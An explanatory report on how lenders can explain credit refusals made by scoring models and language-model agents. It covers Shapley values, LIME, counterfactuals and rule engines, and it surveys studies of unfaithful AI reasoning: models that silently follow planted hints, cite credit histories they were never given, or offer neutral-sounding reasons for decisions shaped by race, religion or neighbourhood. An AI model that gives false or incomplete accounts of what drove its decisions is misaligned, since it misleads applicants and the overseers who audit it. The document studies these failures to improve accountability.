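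LIME, another common method, makes many altered copies of the applicant's record and scores them with the model. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results and reports the factors with the largest coefficients. The formula approximates the model only near that applicant. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for refusals where the applicant and the approved reference are far apart and a linear formula fits the model badly between them.

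### When two facts count only together

Shapley values become harder to interpret when factors interact. Suppose the model deducts 40 points from anyone with both high card use and a recent missed payment. Another applicant has both, so she scores 580 instead of 620 and the lender refuses her.

A reference record with neither a missed payment nor high card use scores 620. If high card use is added first, the score stays at 620, and the missed payment then lowers it by 40. In the opposite order, the missed payment changes nothing and high card use lowers the score by 40. Averaging over the two orders gives each fact a Shapley value of 20, but changing either one alone would restore all 40 points and reverse the refusal.

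A model that deducted 40 points for having at least one of the two facts would give her exactly the same Shapley values.

| | 40 points off only for both facts | 40 points off for either or both |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither fact | 620 | 620 |
| Score with high card use only | 620 | 580 |
| Score with a missed payment only | 620 | 580 |
| Score with both, as she has | 580 | 580 |
| Shapley value of each fact | 20 | 20 |
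| If she changes one fact | Approved | Still refused |

A letter saying that high card use cost her 20 points would be misleading under either model, because no change to her card use alone would raise her score by 20. In the United States the lender could simply list "card use" and "recent missed payment", since it need not explain how a factor counted. That would be accurate in both cases, but she wouldn't know whether she had to change one fact or both. For the first model, a more helpful notice could read:

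> We refused your application because you had both high card use and a recent missed payment. Our scoring model deducts points only when both are present. You would have passed with either one alone.

For the second model, the last two sentences would read, "Our scoring model deducts points if either is present. You would have passed only if neither had been present." Both versions would also suit a European applicant, because they explain how a change in her data would have altered the result.

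Dividing a joint effect can also keep it out of the notice. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in log-odds, a scale on which higher numbers mean a greater risk of default. A short credit history and high card use add 4 when they occur together and nothing otherwise. Late payments add 3 and recent enquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley assigns 2 to each half of the pair, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. But correcting either half of the pair would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender had recorded the applicant's card use incorrectly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

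Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't solve the problem. If either of two facts is enough to trigger the deduction, changing only one leaves the deduction in place, so both would drop off the list. A better approach is to test pairs as well as single factors and rank an interacting pair as one reason. This seems compatible with the US commentary, provided the notice names both facts, because the model scored both.

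A readable model has the same difficulty if it includes interactions. Nair and colleagues show that even a linear formula with two factors and one interaction requires a way to divide the joint effect between the factors. A developer can leave out interactions to simplify the reasons, but the model may then be less accurate.

### Counterfactuals and what an applicant can change

To find a counterfactual explanation, engineers usually look for the closest record that the model would approve:

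find the x′ that minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ pass mark

Here x is the applicant's record, x′ is the changed record, and d measures how large or difficult the change is. An engineer specifies which facts can change and by how much. A search program then looks for the smallest change that reaches the pass mark, and the engineer runs the model on the new record to confirm that it passes.

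The applicant with 490 points needs another 110 to reach 600. Only the factor for missed payments could add that many by itself, but old missed payments can stay on a credit record for years. She could instead earn the maximum for card use and for recent enquiries, which would add 90 and 20 points. Her shortfall was smallest for recent enquiries in all three comparisons, so they would come last among her reasons for refusal, even though they are part of what may be her quickest route to approval.

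Cheon and colleagues measured how often the factors usually given as reasons for a refusal include one that the applicant could change to reverse it. They trained a logistic regression on the records of 5,842 people in HELOC, a public dataset on home-equity credit lines, and used SHAP and LIME to list the four highest-scoring factors for each refusal. In 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists, the applicant couldn't reverse the refusal by changing any one of the four factors alone.

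Only 41.0% of the refused applicants could have won approval by changing a single factor. Another 36.8% had to change at least two, and for 22.2% no possible change would have worked. Even a perfect method would therefore have failed this test for 59% of the refused applicants. But SHAP found such a factor for only 22.7%, just over half of those it could have helped.

The researchers propose ranking factors by responsiveness, which is the share of possible changes to a factor that would reverse the refusal. Suppose an applicant has three loans and could reduce them to two, one or none. If the model would approve her with two or none but not with one, the number of loans has a responsiveness of two-thirds. This ranking gives applicants useful advice, but it can't replace the principal reasons. A factor she can't change, such as an old bankruptcy, may be why the lender refused her, and in that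 case a US lender can't leave it out of the notice.

### The FinRegLab and Stanford study

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study by Stanford researchers and the non-profit research group FinRegLab, tested explanation tools on American credit-bureau data from 2009 to 2017. The main scoring models were two simple ones, including a logistic regression, and two complex ones with hundreds of factors, a boosted-tree model and a neural network. The researchers drew 3,000 credit-card applicants who would be refused because their risk of default, as predicted by one of their models, was above 10%. Five companies and four open-source tools each identified four factors behind every refusal.

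Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers tested the factors indirectly. First, they looked for other applicants who closely matched the refused person on the four factors. If the model approved many of these people, something else must have contributed to the refusal. Second, they changed the four factors, in a favourable direction where possible, and checked whether the refusal became an approval. They also counted how many of the same factors two tools chose. The Shapley column below covers the four tools that chose the factors with the largest adverse values.

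| Average result | Shapley tools | LIME tools | Four random factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching applicants approved, complex models | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Matching applicants approved, logistic regression | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Refusals reversed, complex models | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Refusals reversed, logistic regression | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Factors in common out of four, complex models | 1.8 | 0.3 | Not tested |
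| Factors in common out of four, logistic regression | 2.4 | 1.1 | Not tested |

On the complex models, which people can't read, the Shapley tools worked about as well as they did on the logistic regression, but LIME was barely better than chance. Results also depended on how SHAP was implemented. Two further tools used SHAP but ranked factors by size alone, ignoring whether each factor helped or hurt the applicant. With all six SHAP tools included, agreement on the complex models fell from 1.8 factors to 1.3.

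Even good tools often chose different factors, though some of this disagreement was superficial. One tool might name a 30-day mortgage delinquency and another a 60-day one. When the researchers grouped factors by the kind of information they contained, agreement among the best tools on complex models rose from 1.8 to 2.25. The tests show that the chosen factors were relevant, but can't show that they were the four most important. The study also didn't cover how a lender turns factors into the reason codes that applicants read.

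The companies also had to find changes that could get each applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, their suggestions averaged 8 changes and worked for 80% of applicants. For the neural network, they averaged 137 changes and worked for 27%. Newer methods may need fewer changes. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) reports that, for boosted trees, making the three most important changes was enough in 70% to 100% of cases, and making the top eight was enough in at least 97%. The two studies used different data, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

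### Disagreement and instability in newer work

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 confirm that the choice of comparison group affects the reasons drawn from complex models as well as from scorecards. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records from a known risk formula so they could check a boosted-tree model against it. They compared each of 400 refused applicants with 50 people who had narrowly passed, and repeated the experiment five times. The first reason changed for 7% of applicants when the true formula replaced the model, and for 32% when the 50 people were those most like the applicant instead of a random selection.

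One simulated applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The randomly chosen people also used 53% of their limits on average, but only about half had been late with a payment, so her overdue account was the main reason. The people who resembled her had all been late too, but they used only 27% of their limits, so her use of credit became the main reason. The researchers chose this case because the change was unusually large, but either reason would have correctly described the comparison behind it.

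The lower-ranked reasons on a list may be less reliable than the first. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across models of credit card defaults in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest factors kept similar ranks, while the ranks of those in the middle varied a lot. The study advises caution about citing a factor with an unstable rank in a refusal notice, even if it ranks near the top.

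Other studies disagree about which methods are stable:

- *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP generally more stable than LIME, while DiCE, a tool that generates counterfactuals, was often close to random.
- *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) rated both SHAP and LIME as highly unstable on a neural network, including on home-equity credit data.
- *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found that the type of model matters. On German credit data, LIME explanations scored 0.79 for stability with a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, but 0.64 with one type of boosted trees.

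But a method can give stable explanations because it misses much of what the model does. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped people's ages into bands before training a model. SHAP's values for age shifted by more than ordinary noise, while LIME's mostly didn't. However, LIME's linear formula typically captured only about 55% of the local variation in the model's output, whether or not the ages were in bands.

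Tests of faithfulness can also contradict one another, as Shanklin and colleagues prove for three common ones. Suppose a lender uses the model that deducts 40 points only when both facts are present, and its refusal notice names only card use. One test removes card use, and the score rises to 620, which suggests that card use explains the refusal. Another test keeps card use and removes the rest, and the score again rises to 620, which suggests that it doesn't. The model that deducts points for either fact gives the opposite result on both tests. A lender therefore has to decide what it is claiming in a notice before it can test whether the claim is true.

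### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

A black box is a model that is too complicated for people to understand or that its owner keeps secret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explaining such models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and can do serious harm. She wants developers to build interpretable models instead. Her central argument is that a simpler explanation can't match a black box in every case, because if it did, it could replace the black box. Some explanations must therefore be wrong, and people can't tell whether the one they received is. She also disputes that black boxes are usually more accurate on data made up of meaningful facts, such as income and past payments.

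The argument about imperfect copies works well against LIME, which replaces the model with a simpler formula. It is weaker against baseline Shapley values and counterfactuals, because both methods run the real model. Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by entering the changed record. When calculated in full, baseline Shapley values add up exactly to the gap in scores, although Sudjianto and Burakov warn that this doesn't show the lender chose a suitable comparison.

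Interpretable models don't remove that choice either. The four-factor scorecard's points are visible without a post-hoc method, but it still produced three different first reasons. An applicant or regulator who has the points table can at least see how the choice affected the answer. With a neural network, they would have to run the model many times to find out.

The dispute over accuracy is harder to settle. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, an earlier paper from the FinRegLab project, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) report that more complex models generally predicted better and scored better on measures of fairness. But the project's logistic regression used only a small number of factors, while its complex models used hundreds, so some of the difference may have come from the extra information and not from the less readable form.

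Nair and colleagues found that requiring monotonicity did not reduce accuracy. They trained two neural networks on simulated records of 50,000 card customers and constrained one to be monotone in six of its ten factors. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. On new data, the constrained network scored 0.797 and the unconstrained one 0.787. The difference is small and comes from one simulated dataset, and people still cannot understand a monotone neural network by reading it.

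Neither experiment measures what a lender would lose by using a fully readable model built from the same information. The lender can measure this by training a readable model and a complex one on the same records and comparing their predictions for later applicants. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) recommends always aiming for an interpretable model as accurate as the black box when the stakes are high, and says that most people never try. If the two models perform equally well, the lender has little reason to take on the extra work of validating post-hoc explanations. If the readable model would reject 200 more applicants a year who would have repaid, those applicants have a strong interest in the lender keeping the complex model and proving that its reasons are true.

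## Drawing reasons from a language-model agent

An engineer can calculate Shapley values for a scoring model because the model has a fixed list of factors to change one at a time. An AI agent that reads a loan file has no such list. If the file contains forty pages of bank statements, the applicant's salary could affect the decision, but so could her payments to a pharmacy, her spelling in the reference line of a transfer, and the order in which she uploaded the pages.

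The decision also takes many steps. The agent sorts the documents, extracts figures, perhaps searches a database, writes notes, and then judges the file partly from those notes. In the car-loan case, the mistake happened several steps before the refusal, so an explanation of only the last step would leave it out.

An agent can also write a reason for any decision. The model that generated reasons at Earnest, the student-loan company, sometimes produced none, but a language model rarely fails so visibly. If a lender asks an agent why it refused an applicant, it will usually write a clear and sensible paragraph, whether or not the reasons it gives are true.

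### Where an agent's reasons can come from

Suppose an agent refuses a man a $9,000 loan. The lender could read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote before it answered, which mentions that his income varies from month to month. The lender could also ask the agent afterwards to explain the refusal, and might get "irregular income and a short time in his job".

The lender could also change the file and run the agent again. In this invented case, the agent refuses the original file in 27 of 30 runs. It refuses in 26 if the lender spreads the same yearly income evenly over the months, but in only 4 if the lender removes five payments to a bookmaker. Those payments mattered most, and neither written account mentioned them.

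| Source | What it can support | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | Which facts the agent noted and what it calculated from them | It may omit a fact that changed the answer |
| Explanation requested afterwards | A readable draft of the letter | It is new text, and its content depends on how the lender asks |
| Changing the inputs and running the agent again | Whether a fact made a difference in this file | It tests only the facts that somebody thought to change |
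| Reading or editing the model's internal states | Whether the model represents something such as the applicant's sex, and what happens without it | The lender needs access to the model's internals, and what it finds there may not explain the decision |

A model can draw on reasoning it writes before its answer, which makes that reasoning seem more trustworthy than a later explanation, but the model may not have used it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested whether models use their reasoning by cutting it off after each sentence and checking what answer the model then gave. If the answer stops changing after the second of ten sentences, the other eight probably did not affect it.

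*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that later work found models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, but that their reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to do the task. An agent may well need to write out the sum to add up eleven payslips, but it can treat an applicant as unreliable without writing anything down.

When a model is asked to explain a decision afterwards, its explanation depends on how the request is worded. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that prompting a model to identify the evidence first made its explanations look more like people's, but less faithful to its own behaviour. A lender that revises its prompt until its letters to applicants read well could therefore make them less accurate. The explanation can also differ from run to run, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026)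 points out, and so can the decision.

Changing the inputs gives the most direct evidence of an agent's reasons. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this automatically. It finds an unexpected response, has an investigating agent propose causes, edits the prompt to test each one, and compares the responses. In one case, a model misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had caused most of the errors. A full investigation cost about $1 to $2.

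Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools that read a model's internal states and describe what they represent. Another model had to predict which edits would change the behaviour, and none of the tools made its predictions more accurate than reading the transcript alone. The tools often picked up both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. A lender using such a tool might learn that its agent had represented both "bookmaker" and "refuse", but not whether the first led to the second.

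### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Most experiments on models' written reasoning add something meant to influence the answer and check whether the model reports it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models questions with a feature that favoured one answer, such as the opinion of a supposed expert. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the models' answers shifted towards the favoured one, but the reasoning did not mention the feature.

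Researchers at Anthropic applied the idea in 2025 to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a lender shouldn't take detail as a sign that an account is true.

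Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Among the types of hint, it was lowest, at 35.5%, for those that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. A loan file can contain a similar hint, such as a note that the bank refused the same person last year. The rates also depend on how the cases are classified. When Young classified the same cases in three ways, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

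It matters for a notice whether the acknowledgement appears in the model's reasoning or in its visible answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched each separately for words related to the hint, across 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint.

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
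| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

A letter based only on the agent's final answer could therefore omit something that its earlier reasoning mentions. Keeping the reasoning helps, but in about one in eight cases the reasoning contained no sign of the hint either. A word search is also a crude test, since the reasoning can paraphrase a hint or mention it without indicating that it affected the answer.

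Newer models still follow hints without disclosing it. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them followed simple hints, often without disclosing it, but most rarely followed a hint silently if using it took real computation. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested three commercial models in medicine, a setting closer to professional work. The models followed wrong hints in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude acknowledged the hints about half the time, and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

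These experiments show that a model's explanation can leave out the factor that decided its answer, an omission that US credit law forbids in a notice. They don't show how often this would happen in lending, because the percentages cover only answers that a hint had changed, and an applicant's debts are more natural to mention than a leaked answer key.

### Reasoning without planted hints

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same problem in ordinary questions. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where exactly one answer should be yes. Asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly reasoned from the hemispheres and answered no. When the places were swapped, it gave another argument that looks reasonable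 by itself, that "south" meant little for places on different continents, and answered no again.

The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the contradiction was frequent and fitted a general leaning towards yes or no. By that strict test, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13% of pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning, on 0.04%. But the same Claude model had acknowledged only a quarter of the hints in Anthropic's experiment. A low rate on one test is weak evidence of a low rate on another, so a lender can't rely on a vendor's general claim that its model reasons faithfully.

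The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, descriptions of people and asked for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether an employee would soon leave, and an explanation. Other models then predicted each model's answer about a similar person, who differed in at most two facts. If an explanation reveals what the model relied on, reading it should improve the prediction.

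For every model tested, the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors in predicting the model's behaviour. They were also more useful than explanations from a different model that had given the same answer, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own behaviour that outsiders lack.

But in 5% to 15% of cases the explanation was so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. An applicant can therefore receive a false explanation even if a model's explanations are informative on average. When the task was to predict income, these failures were more common if the two people differed in education or occupation, but differences in sex or race did not affect the rate. So the models had trouble describing how they used ordinary, relevant facts, which are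 most of what a credit notice has to name.

### When the model decides on loans and jobs

Several studies have had language models act as lenders or employers and compared the models' stated reasons with what influenced their decisions. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations. They gave each application to four models twice, once as recorded and once with the figures for a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. The two versions differed only in the neighbourhood's minority share and its relative income, which the researchers matched closely. The models had to approve or refuse each application and choose their reasons from nine standard codes.

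*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. One model proposed features that might matter, such as religion or a formal tone, and the researchers added or removed each feature and compared the decisions. They reported a feature only if the models cited it in their reasoning in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) changed the race or sex that a CV suggested and measured how often models offered an interview.

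| Study | What changed | Effect on decisions | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, mortgages | Neighbourhood | Refusal rates up to about 21 points higher in minority neighbourhoods | More reasons, and different ones, for the same applicant |
| Arcuschin and colleagues, loans | Sex, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency or tone | Approval rates 1.5 to 6 points apart | Usually no mention of the feature |
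| Karvonen and Marks, hiring | Race or sex, from names or other clues | Interview rates up to 12 points apart | Neutral-sounding justifications |

The mortgage study has the clearest example of a false reason. The models received no information about anyone's credit history, but one tuned for finance often cited it. When that model refused applications from Black neighbourhoods in Georgia both with those neighbourhoods' figures and with a white neighbourhood's figures, it cited credit history in 52.6% of the first set of refusals and 45.9% of the second. The difference suggests bias, but the lower figure is almost as troubling, because it means nearly half of those refusals cited information the model didn't have.

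A model can also refuse two groups at similar rates but give them different reasons. Another model, from Mistral, refused both versions at nearly the same rate. But among the New York applications it refused in both versions, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 7.7% of the white-neighbourhood versions. "Other" does not tell an applicant what to correct. None of the nine codes mentioned the neighbourhood, so the model had no accurate code to choose if the neighbourhood had influenced its decision. Earnest's drop-down menu had the same defect.

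The researchers set the models to give the same output every time for the same input, but their reasons were still unreliable. The models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and lacked the credit scores that underwriters normally have. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the missing data may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. A larger model with complete data might do better, but a lender would have to test that.

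In the loan study, the effects were smaller but harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when an added sentence mentioned a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of responses where the decision had changed. One applicant had identical debts in both versions of his application, yet the model treated his debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by his creditworthiness in the other.

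An average shift of 3.7 percentage points means about 90 extra approvals on 2,500 files. The sentence changed the outcome for only a few applicants, so the unfaithful explanations are concentrated among people whose applications were borderline. The researchers caution that an edit can change more than they intended. They also note that some of the features they found may be legitimate grounds for a decision, though even a legitimate ground should appear in the notice if it was a principal reason.

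Telling a model to ignore a feature does not reliably stop that feature from affecting its decisions. In the hiring study, instructions against bias worked in simple tests but failed once the prompt included realistic details such as the company's name and culture. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that bias persisted in all five models told to disregard the candidate's name and gender on Japanese CVs. In the mortgage study, an instruction to ignore the neighbourhood roughly halved one model's average gap, from 12.0 points to 5.6, but slightly widened another's.

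Asking a model what it values does not help much either. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), older GPT models stated that gender should not influence immigration decisions, but their choices slightly favoured women. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) asked models how each factor affected their classifications of financial data, and compared the answers with SHAP measurements of those effects. Some factors that a model described as positive had a strongly negative effect. The models seemed to infer a factor's effect from its name, as a person might guess that "savings" helped.

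### The case that an agent can comply

A lender can remove much of the difficulty by restricting what the agent sees. If a separate step turns the file into twelve named fields, with no name, address or date of birth, the agent again has a list of factors, and the methods used on scoring models become usable. Withholding information works better than telling the model to ignore it, because the model can't use what it never receives. But clues to traits such as race remain in unexpected places. Karvonen and Marks found that models responded to membership of a college's alumni network, which can suggest race even on an anonymous CV. They reduced the gaps between groups to below 2.5 points by editing the model's internal representations of race and sex, which requires access to those internals.

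The lender can then test each reason before sending it. If the draft letter cites irregular income, the lender edits the application to show steady income and runs the agent again. If the refusal rate barely changes, the lender removes that reason from the letter. At the prices Karvonen and colleagues report, even a full search for causes would cost little compared with the rest of handling a mortgage application, although a loan file may be much longer than their prompts.

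*Pramana* (2026) proposes attaching to every stated reason a link to its source and a check that anyone can rerun. Such a record would have exposed the invented credit histories at once, because they had no source to link to. It can't show that a genuine fact affected the decision, so the lender also needs the test.

Once the reasons have been measured, the language model can go back to wording the letter. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) concludes that this role suits language models best in credit risk, where they can put a measured ranking of factors into words but should not replace the method that produced it.

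### The case that it cannot yet

Tests can rule out only the causes that somebody thinks of. The loan study found an effect of formal tone because a model happened to propose tone as a candidate. An agent reading whole documents could respond to something nobody proposed, and its letters would still pass every test the lender ran.

Editing a document is also harder than editing a field. The bookmaker may appear in three months of statements and in the applicant's covering note, so removing one mention may change nothing. If the lender deletes a whole page, the agent may refuse because a page is missing. As with a scoring model, two facts that are each enough for a refusal look irrelevant if the lender changes them one at a time.

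Close cases raise a further problem. If each version of a file gets n runs and about half end in refusal, the standard error of the difference between the two refusal rates is roughly:

√(0.5 ÷ n)

With 30 runs of each version, the error is 13 percentage points, so a real difference of 4 points would be too small to detect. Reducing the error to 2 points would take 1,250 runs of each version. A lender can avoid repeated runs by making the agent always give its most likely answer, but a meaningless change, such as a different order of pages, might then reverse the decision. Karvonen and colleagues excluded unstable cases like this from their evaluation, but a lender can't exclude an applicant and may have to explain to her a decision that has no stable reason.

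Even a model given full information about how a decision was made can omit part of the explanation. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) used fixed rules to decide matters such as food assistance, public housing and student aid, then gave 20 language models the rules, the application and the result to explain. In one case, a family had assets above the limit for public housing and owned a suitable home. Either fact disqualified the family, but the model mentioned only the assets. If the family spent them down and reapplied, the housing authority would still refuse it because of the home.

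In 37% of the 17,859 explanations that fully covered one true reason, changing everything cited would still have left the person without the benefit. The strongest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, avoided this flaw in 92% to 99% of cases with several reasons. With four or more independent reasons, though, the rate was below 80% in six of nine tests of frontier and reasoning models. Asking for every rule that applied helped the weaker models. The tested models were given the true decision procedure, which an agent explaining its own judgement does not have.

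### "Factors actually considered"

The official commentary on US credit law requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". For a scorecard, the factors scored are the ones in the points table. For an agent, which factors count depends on the meaning of "considered". It could mean that a fact was in the file, that the agent wrote about it, or that it affected the result.

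If a reason only has to be in the file, a log of the documents the agent opened would be enough to check it. This lenient test would rule out the invented credit histories, but almost any other reason would pass, and the lender still would not know which few were the principal ones.

Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a man's debt-to-income ratio at length when it refused him a loan, but it also discussed the ratio when it approved the same man with a different sentence about religion. If a reason only has to appear in the agent's written reasoning, a notice citing the ratio would be lawful even though religion had changed the decision. That would defeat a main purpose of the duty, since, as Shanklin and colleagues point out, a lender could give an innocuous reason when the actual basis for the refusal was a protected characteristic.

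The third meaning, that the factor affected the result, fits the rest of the commentary best. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) notes that neither the statutes nor the regulation defines a principal reason well, but quotes the requirement that a lender disclose "the actual reasons for denial". If removing a factor would not have changed the decision, it is hard to call that factor an actual reason, unless another factor was enough for a refusal by itself.

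On that reading, an agent that receives a dozen named fields can comply if the lender tests the agent's reasons, alone and in combination, and keeps the results. The law requires only the principal reasons, so the lender doesn't have to trace each step of the computation. An agent that reads whole files and explains its decisions in its own words can't yet be relied on to comply. Many of its letters may well be true, but the lender has no good way to tell which. The GDPR's requirement to explain the principles "actually applied" leads to much the same result, because a plausible account of a different calculation also failed under the GDPR.

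The reason given for the car-loan refusal would pass the test. If the lender raised the income figure to $4,200 and ran the last step again, the agent would approve the loan, so "debt relative to income" was an actual reason. The lender could also delete the payslips from the applicant's second job and run the whole agent again. The result would be the same, and the lender would learn that the agent had never used those payslips.

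## Putting fixed rules around an agent

A lender that can't trust an agent's account of its own decisions can restrict the agent to reading documents or making recommendations, and leave the decision to fixed rules, a scoring model or a person. The lender can also let the agent decide but limit its choices. The reasons for a refusal come from different sources in these designs, which affects which duties are easier to meet.

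| Design | What decides | Where the reasons come from | Duties it eases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gathers facts and a rule engine decides | The written rules | The condition that failed and the figure it tested | US credit notices, GDPR explanations and Finland's demand for written rules |
| A learned score feeds fixed cut-offs and reason codes | In effect, the score | The factors that moved the score | US credit notices, if the lender has validated its way of choosing reasons |
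| The agent decides within limits set by rules | A rule where a limit applies, otherwise the agent | The rule, or tests of the agent | Notices for the refusals that a rule makes |
| The agent recommends and a person decides | The person, if she really considers the case | Her own reasons, including how she used the recommendation | Restrictions on full automation, such as those in the GDPR and Italian law |

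A cut-off on a learned score is a fixed rule, but it doesn't provide a usable reason. Since the SCHUFA ruling, a European scoring agency may have to explain the score as a decision in itself. Reason codes are also fixed, but someone has to link each code to the factors it covers and update the links whenever the model changes.

Fixed limits on an agent produce clear reasons only for the applicants they rule out. Suppose a lender bars its agent from approving anyone who earns less than $3,000 a month. The lender can give a clear reason to an applicant who earns $2,500, but if the agent refuses someone who earns $4,000, the lender still has to explain the agent's judgement.

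A lender could let the agent approve credit applications but never refuse them. Any application it didn't approve would go to a person, who would decide afresh. US credit law requires reasons mainly for refusals and worse terms, so the agent would no longer make the decisions that are hardest to explain. The lender would still need to check for discrimination, because the agent might approve some groups more readily than others. It would also need to make sure that staff don't automatically refuse every application the agent sends them.

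### A correct rule and a wrong income

A rule engine can give a wrong reason for its decision if the agent supplies wrong facts, so letting the engine decide is less safe than it looks. Suppose a lender's rule requires a monthly income of $3,000. An applicant earns $3,150, made up of $2,850 in base pay and $300 in overtime. The agent misses the overtime, which is on a separate line of the payslip, and reports her income as $2,850. The engine refuses her, and the letter gives "income below $3,000 a month" as the reason.

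As in the car-loan case, the engine applied the rule correctly and the letter accurately describes what it did, but the stated reason is false because her income is above the limit.

Such errors add up across a file. If an agent reads six fields, gets each one right 99% of the time, and makes its errors independently, the share of files with no error is:

0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94

About 59 of every 1,000 files would contain at least one error, though many of the errors wouldn't change the decision. A more detailed rulebook needs more facts, so there are more chances for error. With 20 fields, only about 82% of files would be free of error. In practice the errors probably aren't independent, since a payslip with overtime or a second employer is harder to read than an ordinary one. More files might then be free of error, but the errors would be concentrated among the same kinds of applicant.

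The rule layer shifts the need for explanation from the decision to the facts behind it. The applicant could correct the mistake if the letter said, "We counted $2,850 in base pay from your March payslip and no other income." To write that sentence, the lender needs a record of what the agent read and where it found it.

Some fields also contain a judgement. Suppose the lender counts overtime only if it is "regular", and the agent enters $2,850, leaving out the overtime, because it considers three months too short to count as regular. The agent has read the payslip correctly, but it has in effect decided the case, and the engine has only compared two numbers. The lender would have to explain the agent's view of "regular" as it would any other decision by an agent.

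*A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) describes a system that separates the language model's reading from the fixed rules more carefully. Fixed rules check whether a bill exceeds the maximum count for an item or combines items that exclude each other. The language model judges only whether the documentation supports each item under the applicable rule. The system records a code for each result, along with any passages it used as evidence. It can also return "not evaluable", for example when it can't tell which version of a rule applies. A lender could use the same outcome when an income figure has no source or two documents disagree.

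A model may not report such a disagreement unless someone asks it to check. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, added contradictions to tax cases, such as a statement that a couple filed jointly in a case where they filed separately. The four most accurate models returned the original answer in 63% to 76% of the contradictory cases, without any warning. When the researchers asked the same models only to check the facts, the models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Adding this check lowered accuracy on cases without contradictions by at most about five percentage points.

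The check would catch the missing overtime only if another document, such as a bank statement, contradicted the income figure. It is of little use for finding gaps, because the models flagged 80% of the sound cases as missing something.

### Turning law into code

A rule engine also needs rules that match the law. "Rules as code" means writing laws and regulations in a form that software can run. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), New Zealand began a programme in 2018, Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since the same year, and France's public finance administration has written parts of its tax law as code. Most of this work is still at the pilot stage and covers prescriptive rules, such as those on tax and benefit eligibility.

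Even prescriptive law can be hard to code correctly. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) wrote a program to decide whether Korean companies were small or medium-sized enterprises, a status that brings tax and other advantages. The law changed in 2015, but a transitional provision let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. This provision is in an addendum, not the main text.

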